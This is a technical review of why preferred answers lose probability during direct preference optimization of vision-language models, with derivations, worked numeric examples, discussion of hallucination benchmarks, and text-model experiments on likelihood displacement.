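# Falling probability of preferred answers in vision-language DPO, and reward anchors as a remedy

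## Training a vision-language model on pairs of answers

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. In the usual design, which Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, a vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, a connecting module fits those vectors to the language model's own representation of words, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These models often hallucinate, meaning they make statements that the image does not support. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to check answers from several models and found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of the answers from GPT-4V, the most advanced of them.

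Developers often use preference training to correct vision-language models. They collect pairs of answers to the same image and question, mark the better answer in each pair, and train the model to favour it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with a single loss function. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it for text-only models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and other researchers soon extended it to vision-language models.

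The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so the better answer can become less probable while the loss improves. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports it in vision-language models and adds a reward anchor, a loss term that increases when the better answer becomes less probable. It is less clear whether such terms make answers more faithful to the image or only keep training stable.

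### One preference pair

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) includes an example that can be used as a preference pair. The image shows a motorcycle with no rider parked at the side of a road, and the question is "What is the gender of the person riding the motorcycle in the image?" The chosen answer can be the correct one, "No one is riding the motorcycle in the image". The rejected answer can come from LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, which answered that the rider is a woman.

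A second version of LLaVA, with extra fine-tuning, replied that the rider is a man. Both replies accept the question's false premise. A question about a rider suggests that there is one, so someone who read it without seeing the picture would probably also guess "man" or "woman". This expectation, based on the text alone, is called the language prior.

Research groups obtain their pairs in different ways:

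- Sun and colleagues paid crowdworkers to compare two sampled answers and pick the one with fewer hallucinations, at a cost of about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons.
- Yu and colleagues asked annotators to rewrite only the wrong segments of an answer. Their 1,400 corrected answers average 64.4 words, with 2.65 corrected segments each.
- Yang and colleagues gave the correcting to GPT-4V.
- For mDPO, Wang and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs from an existing collection of answers by 12 models.

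If the chosen answer has been corrected or comes from another model, it may be one that the model in training would almost never have written.

### Log probability, implicit reward and margin

A language model assigns a probability to each token given everything before it. The log probability of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens. For an image *m*, a question *q* and an answer *y* with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on:

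$$\log \pi(y \mid m, q) = \sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid m, q, y_{<i})$$

If an answer has ten tokens and each has probability 0.8, the log probability is about −2.2 and the model would write exactly that answer about 11% of the time. With a hundred such tokens, the log probability is about −22, or roughly two chances in ten billion. Long answers are improbable even when every word is likely, so the raw log probability is a poor measure of quality, and DPO uses the change in log probability instead.

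It measures that change against the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The implicit reward of an answer is

$$r(m, q, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m, q)}$$

where π_θ is the model in training and π_ref the reference model. When the two are identical, as they are at the first step of ordinary DPO, every implicit reward is zero. A positive value means that the answer has become more probable than it was, and a negative value that it has become less probable.

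The constant β sets the scale of the implicit reward. In the reinforcement-learning problem behind DPO, it controls the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the reference model. Wang and colleagues used 0.1 for mDPO, and Yu and colleagues used 0.5 for RLHF-V. An implicit reward of −1 therefore means that log probability fell by 10 in the mDPO setting but by only 2 in the RLHF-V setting. Reward curves from different papers are comparable only after each is divided by its own β.

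The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer, *y_w*, minus that of the rejected answer, *y_l*. The DPO loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(m,q,y_w) - r(m,q,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Rafailov and colleagues derive this formula from the standard aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. The exact solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives the logarithm in the definition above plus a term, β log *Z*, that depends on the image and question but not on the answer. They also assume the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference in reward. The *Z*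 term is the same for both answers, so it cancels. This leaves the negative log of the probability, according to the model in training, that the annotator would choose as they did.

### Equal margins give equal losses

That cancellation makes DPO practical, since *Z* can't be computed over all possible answers. It also means the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, not on how high either reward is. The table shows three states of the motorcycle pair, with invented rewards and β = 0.1.

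| State | Reward, chosen | Reward, rejected | Margin | Loss | Change in log probability, chosen | Change in log probability, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0.049 | +20 | −10 |
| B | −5 | −8 | 3 | 0.049 | −50 | −80 |

A developer would want state A. In state B, both answers have become less probable than they were at the start, but the loss is the same as in A. The next training step is also equally strong, because the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive weights each pair by σ(*r_l* − *r_w*), which is 0.047 in both states. Nothing in the loss moves a model in state B back towards A.

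A fall of 50 in log-probability is large for so short a sentence. If "No one is riding the motorcycle in the image" has about ten tokens, the average token's probability has dropped to less than 1% of its former value. Over a hundred tokens, the same fall would leave the average token with about 60% of its former probability.

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt, and they show that equivalent functions imply the same human preferences and the same optimal model. Adding −7 to the reward of every possible answer would therefore change neither. This result does not cover state B, which shifts the two answers in the pair but cannot shift all answers, because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one. If both answers in the pair lost probability, other answers gained it. The DPO loss on this pair is the same whether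 that probability went to a good paraphrase ("The motorcycle is parked and has no rider"), a different hallucination, or gibberish.

### Stable training and better grounding

Preventing state B and improving the model's use of the picture are separate goals, because a change to the loss might achieve the first without the second.

In stable training, chosen answers keep their probability, the model's output does not degenerate, and the model retains its general skill. Researchers can check these fairly directly by logging the implicit reward of chosen answers during training, counting broken outputs, and rerunning ordinary tests of general skill. To measure broken outputs, Yang and colleagues report how often a model repeats a phrase or sentence without ever ending its answer. Sun and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning and not DPO, tested their models on MMBench, a multiple-choice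 test of visual skills. After preference training, their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 52.1% to 51.4%, while their 13-billion-parameter model rose from 57.5% to 60.1%.

Better grounding means that answers depend on, and agree with, what the image shows. This is harder to establish than stable training, because a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose training raises the probability of "No one is riding the motorcycle" for every question about a motorcyclist, even when the photograph shows a rider. The chosen answer has kept its probability, so training is stable by that test, but grounding has not improved. Conversely, grounding can improve while the probability of the exact chosen sentence falls, because the model may now prefer an equally correct wording.

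Evidence suggests that the language prior contributes to grounding failures. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compared the mistakes of captioning systems with the guesses of a language model that could not see the image. Systems that hallucinated more tended to make mistakes that the language model would also have made, such as adding a fork to a plate of broccoli. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported common living-room objects in 25.2% of cases across their whole test set, and in 41.8% when the picture showed a living room.

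### What the benchmarks measure

Most of the evidence on hallucination after preference training comes from four benchmarks. They grade the text the model writes and don't measure the probability it assigns to chosen answers.

**CHAIR and Object HalBench.** CHAIR, from Rohrbach and colleagues, measures hallucinated objects, meaning those that a description names but the image lacks. A program searches the text for 80 object types, maps synonyms onto them (so that "player" counts as "person"), and compares the result with human labels and captions from the COCO photo dataset. CHAIR_i is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated. CHAIR_s is the share of sentences, or in later work of whole answers, with at least one hallucinated object. Object HalBench applies both rates to detailed descriptions. Yu and colleagues expanded it to eight prompts, and the mDPO experiments used that version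 on 300 instances. Yang and colleagues warn that some studies use only 50.

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides a set of 1,004 images with labels for 337 kinds of object. The main task is to describe the image. A program extracts the nouns from the description and matches them with the labels, so no language model is used in the grading. AMBER reports four scores: its own CHAIR figure, the share of answers with any hallucination, the share of mentioned objects that are on a list of likely mistakes for that image, and coverage, the share of labelled objects that the answer mentions. A separate part has yes/no questions about objects, attributes and relations.

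MMHalBench, by Sun and colleagues, has 96 open-ended questions of eight types. One type, like the motorcycle question, asks about things that are not in the picture. GPT-4 grades each answer from zero to six, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers that score below three. The original grader cannot see the image, so it reads the names of the objects in it and a reference answer written by a person.

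Researchers disagree on how far to trust that grader. Sun and colleagues checked it on the answers of two models and found that it agreed with human judgments 94% of the time. Yu and colleagues judged GPT-4 unreliable at spotting hallucinations on this benchmark, because the text notes on each image are incomplete, and had people do that part instead. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports that its team disagreed with the score on about 20% of the wins and losses they checked by hand, and it offers a version whose grader also receives the image. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so one answer moves the hallucination rate by about a percentage point, and the sampling error on a rate near 50% is about five points. A gap of two or three points between two training methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

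*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?", with replies checked against object labels. Half of the questions concern objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen in three settings: at random, from objects common across the dataset, or, in the "adversarial" setting, from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. Each setting has 3,000 questions, six for each of 500 images. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the full version as spanning three datasets and 27,000 questions. Some early models answered "yes" to nearly everything. One did so for every adversarial question and got an F1 score of 66.67 despite only 50% accuracy.

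These tests remain in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) reports CHAIR scores, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE.

### Fewer claims, fewer hallucinations

A model can lower its hallucination rate by mentioning fewer objects, even if it is no better at recognizing them. Suppose the labels for the motorcycle picture are motorcycle, road, tree and fence. A description that names a motorcycle, a road and a rider has one hallucinated object out of three and covers two of the four labels. A description that says only "a motorcycle" has no hallucinated objects but covers only one label.

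Answer length has a large effect on hallucination scores in practice. Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for a "short caption" and then for a "brief description", and its CHAIR_i rose from 10.5 to 18.8. The best model in that comparison wrote captions of about eight words. Sun and colleagues also caution that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHalBench. AMBER reports coverage for this reason, and *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) adds a similar recall figure to CHAIR. When the AMBER team cut answers off at different lengths, longer answers tended to have both higher coverage and more hallucination.

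It is hard to tell from Yang and colleagues' results whether their method made the model better at recognizing objects or only more cautious. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, their training cut the share of AMBER answers containing a hallucination from 34.7% to 11.6%, while coverage fell from 51.6% to 47.9%. Hallucination fell much more than coverage, which suggests that the model was not simply saying less. But the AMBER team also found that hallucinated objects cluster in the middle and later parts of an answer, so a model that merely stopped sooner could lose many hallucinations and only a little coverage. On POPE's adversarial questions, the same model's precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6% because it said "yes" less often, but its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. Accuracy should have risen if the model had become better at telling which objects were present. Yang and colleagues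 describe the trained models as slightly conservative, avoiding uncertain claims and losing some detail.

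## Theory: how a loss on pairs can make the better answer less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it permits the chosen answer's probability to fall, but this does not explain why the probability often falls in training. The leading explanation is that both answers' probabilities depend on the same parameters, so a training step that lowers the rejected answer's probability can also lower the chosen answer's. Researchers have also traced the fall to how developers prepare the reference model and to the solutions that the loss allows.

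### One training step

Let *g_w* be the gradient of the chosen answer's log probability. It is the direction in which to change the parameters so that this log probability rises fastest, and its length gives the rate of the rise. Let *g_l* be the same for the rejected answer. The derivative of −log σ(*z*) with respect to the margin *z* is −σ(−*z*). The reference model never changes, so it contributes no gradient, and the gradient of the margin is β(*g_w* − *g_l*). The chain rule then gives

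$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta c\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad c = \sigma(r_l - r_w)$$

The weight *c* starts at 0.5, when both implicit rewards are zero, and shrinks as the margin grows.

One step of gradient descent with step size η moves the parameters by ηβ*c*(*g_w* − *g_l*). For a small step, an answer's log probability changes by roughly the inner product of this move with the answer's own gradient. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, use this approximation to obtain

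$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right), \qquad C = \eta\beta c$$

The squared length ‖*g_w*‖² is the gain from pushing the chosen answer's probability up. The inner product ⟨*g_w*, *g_l*⟩ is the side effect on the chosen answer of pushing the rejected answer's probability down, and it is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. The chosen answer's probability rises only if ‖*g_w*‖² exceeds ⟨*g_w*, *g_l*⟩. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence on the inner product "gradient entanglement".

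Suppose the squared lengths are 1 for the chosen answer and 4 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 1.5. At the start of training *c* is 0.5, and if β and η are 1, *C* is also 0.5. The chosen answer's log probability changes by 0.5 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.25, and the rejected answer's by 0.5 × (1.5 − 4) = −1.25. Both answers become less probable, the chosen one by about 22%, but the margin grows by 1.0 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313.

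The table sets this case beside two others with the same *C*.

| Squared length, chosen | Squared length, rejected | Inner product | Change, chosen | Change, rejected | Growth of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | +0.25 | −1.75 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | −0.25 | −1.25 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | +1.25 | +0.25 | 1.0 |

The margin grows in every row, because its growth is *C* times the squared length of *g_w* − *g_l*, which can't be negative. The last row is also a problem if the developer wants to suppress the rejected answer, for example because it is unsafe.

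The chosen answer can become less likely only if its gradient overlaps with the rejected answer's and the rejected answer's gradient has the larger norm. The inner product of the two gradients can't exceed the product of their norms, so if the norms are equal, it can't exceed either squared norm, and neither answer's probability moves in the wrong direction. Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected answer's gradient often has the larger norm, and they note that a large difference in length between the answers can make one norm much larger than the other.

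The weight *c* multiplies both changes, so it cannot reverse the direction of either, but weighting the two gradients differently can. If a modified loss multiplies *g_w* by *d_w* and *g_l* by *d_l*, the chosen answer becomes more likely when the inner product is below (*d_w*/*d_l*)‖*g_w*‖². Both weights are 0.5 in the worked example. Raising only *d_w* above 0.75 stops the chosen answer from becoming less likely, but raising it above about 1.33 makes the rejected answer more likely too. A loss term that directly favours the chosen answer, such as a reward anchor or a supervised term, increases *d_w*.

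These formulas assume one pair, a small step and plain gradient descent. Real training averages the gradients of many pairs and commonly uses optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the step for each parameter, so the inner product that matters in practice is not exactly the one in the formula.

### Why the gradients overlap

If every answer had its own independent probability, DPO would behave as its users expect. For this simplified case, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that one step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the current model predicts. A chosen answer that appears in a single pair has won all its comparisons, and the model always predicts less than 100%, so the answer's probability should rise.

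When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the probability of the chosen answer rose and that of the rejected answer fell. An answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, although the simplified theory predicts no change for answers outside the pair. When they took one step on a whole set of pairs, many chosen answers became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between answers, which cause the update for one pair to change the probabilities of answers in other pairs.

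The answers within a pair also overlap, most obviously when they share words. Consider "The red motorcycle is parked by the road" as the chosen answer and the same sentence with "blue" as the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues analyse pairs like this in a toy model and find a different effect at each position:

- Before the differing word, the upward and downward pushes cancel, because both answers have the same word in the same context.
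- At the differing word, "red" gains probability.
- After it, each shared word loses probability in the chosen answer.

The shared ending loses probability because the push on a word's score gets smaller as the word's probability rises. If "parked" has probability 0.9 in the chosen answer and 0.7 in the rejected one, the upward push on its score is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.3. In the toy model, these combine into a net push of −0.2. This relies on an assumption from earlier work that shared words are at least as probable after the chosen word as after the rejected one. Each drop may be small, but the drops add up over a long shared ending.

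Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, on positive and negative tweets. The chosen answer gave the right sentiment and the rejected answer the wrong one. The chosen answer became more likely when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative". It became less likely when both answers ended in "sentiment", and its probability fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of the two answers also became more similar as the shared ending grew. In a word-by-word comparison, the gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those of some identical words were almost parallel.

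The experiment supports the role of shared words more strongly than the exact threshold. In both cases with a shared ending, the measured gradients met the condition for the chosen answer's probability to rise, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest the one-step approximation is too loose.

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tries to remove the overlap by leaving the same fixed set of frequent tokens out of both answers' scores. According to the paper, these tokens occur on both sides of preference pairs but do little to distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one. Masking them made the two answers' gradients less similar at fixed points in training. The paper does not present this as a general solution, because the model's internal representations of the two answers can still overlap.

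### Likelihood displacement with a single token

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, give likelihood displacement its formal definition. Let *D* be a set of preference pairs, and suppose that training has lowered the loss on *D*. Likelihood displacement has occurred if the average log probability of the chosen answers has also fallen:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in D} \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_w \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in D} \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_w \mid x)$$

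Here *x* is the prompt. If training starts from the reference model, the inequality means that the average implicit reward of the chosen answers is negative. Some chosen answers may still become more likely. Razin and colleagues define displacement for a single pair in the same way.

They call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For the motorcycle without a rider, a shift to "The motorcycle is parked and has no rider" would be benign, while a shift to "A man is riding it" would be catastrophic.

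In their simplest experiments, Razin and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The prompt contained a statement, and the model replied with one token to say whether it agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped further, from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the gains went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

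Razin and colleagues' explanation concerns the last step of a language model's computation. The model represents the prompt and any text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding. A token's score is the inner product of the two, and the model converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Razin and colleagues simplify by treating hidden embeddings as parameters that training can change directly. DPO then moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, and every other token's score changes according to how well its unembedding aligns with that direction.

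An example with invented two-dimensional vectors shows how "Yes" can become more likely. The hidden embedding starts at (0.5, 3.5). The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (1, 1), so a step that adds this difference moves the embedding to (1.5, 4.5).

| Token | Unembedding | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
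| "Never" (rejected) | (−2, 0) | −2 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| "Yes" | (2, 0) | +2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The first number roughly represents agreement. "Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so a move away from "Never" is also a move towards "Yes". The score of "No" stays the same, but its probability falls because the score of "Yes" rises. This example leaves out changes to the unembeddings. In the full analysis, which includes them, the chosen token's log probability falls faster when its unembedding is more similar to the rejected token's, and when the unembeddings of other probable tokens align with the direction of the step.

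This result seems to contradict a theorem by Yuan and colleagues, in which the probability of the chosen answer always rises if both answers are single tokens. But Yuan and colleagues fix the hidden embedding and train only the last layer, so raising the score of "No" does not also raise the score of "Yes". Razin and colleagues also let the hidden embedding change, which changes the score of every token. Ordinary training changes both the embedding and the last layer, so neither theorem shows which effect will dominate in a given model.

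### A score for finding risky pairs

With longer answers, displacement also depends on the hidden embeddings at every position. Razin and colleagues condense this into the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let *H_w* be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and *H_l* the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

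A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. Its formula has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients. The score takes much less compute, since it needs one pass of the model over the data and no training. The full theorem gives each pair of positions its own coefficient between −2 and 2. The score sets all the coefficients to one, which Razin and colleagues justify by showing that they are mostly positive in practice.

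To test the score, they ranked the pairs in two text datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and took subsets of 512 pairs at five points from the bottom to the top of each ranking. They trained three models separately on each subset. On UltraFeedback, the change in the chosen answers' log probability followed the ranking exactly, rising in the subsets with the lowest scores and falling further as the score increased.

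Other measures of similarity predicted displacement much less well. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several papers blame similar answers for displacement but measure similarity in different ways. Razin and colleagues found that one common measure, edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other), did not predict displacement. The chosen answers became more likely in almost every subset they selected by it. This weakens the idea that shared words are the main cause in ordinary data. The reason may be that nearly identical answers can have nearly identical gradients. In that case *g_w* − *g_l* is small, and by the one-step formula neither answer's probability changes much in one step.

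Pairs with a high CHES score often have a rejected answer that is longer than the chosen one. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive, so each extra token in the rejected answer tends to raise the score. Razin and colleagues therefore adjusted the score for length before using it to filter data in a later experiment, in which DPO had made models refuse fewer unsafe requests.

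### When chosen answers resemble the reference model's own

A fall in the average can also follow from how developers prepare the reference model. They often fine-tune a model on the chosen answers first and use the result as the reference model. The chosen answers then resemble samples from it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, work out the consequence, following an argument from Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*:

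$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{chosen}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The average log ratio of the chosen answers therefore starts at zero and can only fall as the model moves away from the reference.

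The average log ratio of trained to reference probabilities falls even if the model improves. Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, from best to worst, and training changes them to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The best answer is now more likely, but the average log ratio, weighted by the reference probabilities, is −0.09. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also compared the fall in the chosen answers' average implicit reward with the quality of summaries written by models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. As the reward fell, quality at first improved, then declined. They conclude that some fall is not necessarily harmful and may even be necessary for improvement.

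The argument concerns an average, so it allows individual chosen answers to rise. It also depends on the chosen answers resembling the reference model's own. If they come from some other distribution *p*, an exact identity replaces the approximation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \text{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \text{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

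The average can now be positive, up to the distance between *p* and the reference model. If the chosen answers come from a stronger model, training can make them more probable, so a fall in their probability needs another explanation.

Displacement does not require prior fine-tuning on the chosen answers either. Razin and colleagues found similar falls in probability in their one-token experiments when they started from base models without this fine-tuning.

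### Whether the optimum itself lowers the chosen answer

The chosen answer can lose probability in DPO's intended solution as well as during single training steps. In that solution, the constant *Z* that normalizes the probabilities is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's own answers. A chosen answer gains probability only if its exp(reward/β) exceeds *Z*. If the reference model usually writes something better than both answers in a pair, the intended solution lowers the probability of both.

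However, other solutions can have the same loss. The motorcycle pair, for example, had the same loss in states A and B. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *C-3DPO* that even the minimum of the loss fixes only the ratio of the two probabilities. Both can therefore be far lower there than at the start.

The probability that preferred answers lose may go to answers that never appear in the data. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) describes solutions that give chosen answers almost no probability and put the rest on text outside the training set, much of it degenerate. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues construct a case with three possible answers in which the data contain only contradictory comparisons of two of them. The loss is lowest whenever those two are equally probable, even when the third answer has nearly all the probability.

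These results establish that an optimum *can* lower the chosen answer. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, ask when it must. They replace the KL penalty in the reinforcement-learning problem behind DPO with a general f-divergence. For a function *f* with *f*(1) = 0, this is

$$D_f(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

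Choosing *f*(*t*) = *t* log *t* gives the KL divergence and ordinary DPO. Pipano and colleagues prove that the same DPO loss also follows from a different optimization problem, in which the penalty counts only the answers in the preference data. The model can then move probability to any other answer without penalty.

The effect on the answers in the data depends on where *f* is lowest. For KL, this is at *t* = 1/e, or about 0.37, where *f* is about −0.37. In the ordinary problem, penalties on other answers outweigh this negative value, because the total divergence can't be negative. If the penalty covers only the answers in the data, cutting their probability to 37% of its reference value makes the penalty negative, which raises the objective. Pipano and colleagues prove that every optimum of the restricted problem cuts the probability of these answers, including the chosen ones, at least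 that far, as long as some answer outside the data has a reward at least as high. That condition is easy to meet when the data contain only two answers to a prompt.

For KL, their general solution implies that the log probability of an answer with reward *r* changes by exactly −1 − (*r̂* − *r*)/β, where *r̂* is the reward of the best answer outside the data. With β = 0.1, the log probability falls by 3 for a chosen answer whose reward is 0.2 below *r̂*, and by 6 for a rejected answer whose reward is 0.5 below it. Both answers become less likely, even though the gap between them is correct for their rewards.

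Pipano and colleagues call *f* displacement-resistant if its lowest point is at *t* = 1 or above. They prove that this condition is necessary to avoid the forced fall, but not that it is sufficient. Their replacement, *f*(*t*) = (log *t*)²/2, meets the condition. In their experiments, chosen answers still lost probability, but less than under DPO.

The proof covers optimal solutions, not how training reaches them. It also covers only one of two problems that lead to the DPO loss, so it does not imply that every minimum of that loss makes the chosen answer less likely. The evidence on whether falls in probability persist during training is mixed. When Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on summaries, 99.63% of the chosen answers whose probability fell in the first pass through the data kept falling in each of the next three. With a much smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct,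 trained on UltraFeedback, only 35.57% did.

### The same mathematics with an image

The formulas in these derivations are the same whether the prompt *x* is a question alone or an image and a question together. *ACPO* (2026), a paper about displacement in vision-language models, also describes the problem using a generic prompt and the standard DPO loss.

Vision-language training applies the same formulas to different data. When annotators rewrite only the wrong segments of an answer, as Yu and colleagues had them do, the original and corrected answers share most of their words, as in the toy model of the red and blue motorcycles. When the chosen answers come from other models, the KL argument no longer implies that their average log-probability must fall. Both answers also follow the same image, which might make their hidden embeddings more similar, but Yuan and colleagues and Razin and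 colleagues tested only text models.

The theory gives little guidance on whether lost probability goes to answers that ignore the picture. In the one-token analysis, tokens gain probability if their vectors align with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, whether or not the language prior favours them. Razin and colleagues add that it is hard to describe in general which longer answers will gain. The claim in *ACPO* that the lost probability goes to language priors is therefore empirical.

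## Text-model experiments: what falls, and when it does harm

Researchers have measured likelihood displacement mostly in text-only language models. In these experiments, chosen answers often lose probability during DPO, both on the training pairs and on new prompts. Some of the models then behave much worse, but others write better answers than before, so the size of the drop is a poor predictor of harm.

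### A slow rise, then a decline

In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked the log probabilities of chosen and rejected answers while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, with DPO. Rejected answers lost probability throughout, while chosen answers gained slowly at first and then declined too.

The team also computed ‖*g_w*‖² − ⟨*g_w*, *g_l*⟩, whose sign determines whether the chosen answer becomes more or less likely in the one-step analysis. This difference began positive and turned negative, consistent with the rise and fall in the chosen answers' probability. The sign for a pair can therefore change during training, so gradients measured beforehand do not determine whether the chosen answer will end up less likely.

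Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, tested whether DPO also lowers the probability of preferred answers to prompts outside the training set. They took a version of Llama 3-8B already fine-tuned on ordinary conversations, trained it with DPO for one pass through UltraFeedback, and scored answers from the dataset's held-out test portion. Before DPO, most chosen and rejected answers had probabilities near the top of the range. After DPO, far fewer did. Some answers became more probable, but the average probability fell for both kinds.

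They also measured how often the gradients of the two answers have a positive inner product in real data. Before preference training, this was true for 71.4% of the test pairs. By the one-step formula, the probability of the chosen answer can fall only for these pairs, though it may not fall for all of them.

### Below the start or below a peak

If a chosen answer's probability rises and then declines, the reported fall depends on where the measurement begins. Razin and colleagues use the formal definition of displacement, which compares the end of training with its start, but in their one-token experiments they report the largest drop between any two training steps, which can begin at a peak.

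The difference is large in one of their cases. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.87 in the first five steps, to 0.96, then fell to 0.27 by step 100. That was still about 0.18 higher than at the start, so the fall does not count as displacement under the formal definition.

Timing also matters for the best-known example, in which training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and it was among the biggest gainers in every run that Razin and colleagues kept. After 25 steps, the largest gains were for "no" and "No" with a space in front, which together had gained about 0.99, so almost no probability can have been left for "Yes". In this case, the harmful shift lasted only for the early part of training.

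### Totals and averages

Papers also differ in whether they sum the log probabilities of an answer's tokens or average them. In a long answer, a small average fall per token can produce a large total fall.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, on held-out chosen answers. Lower values mean the model predicts the text better. The model trained with DPO had a perplexity of 19.0, and a model trained with their modified loss, which gives the rejected answer less weight, had 4.5. These correspond to typical token probabilities of about 5% and 22%, a gap of about 145 in log probability over a 100-token answer. This compares two trained models, so it doesn't show how far the probability of chosen answers had fallen from its starting point in either one.

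Razin and colleagues report log probabilities summed over whole answers. In one of their experiments, the log probability of the chosen answers fell by 48 on average, but the drop per token depends on how long the answers were.

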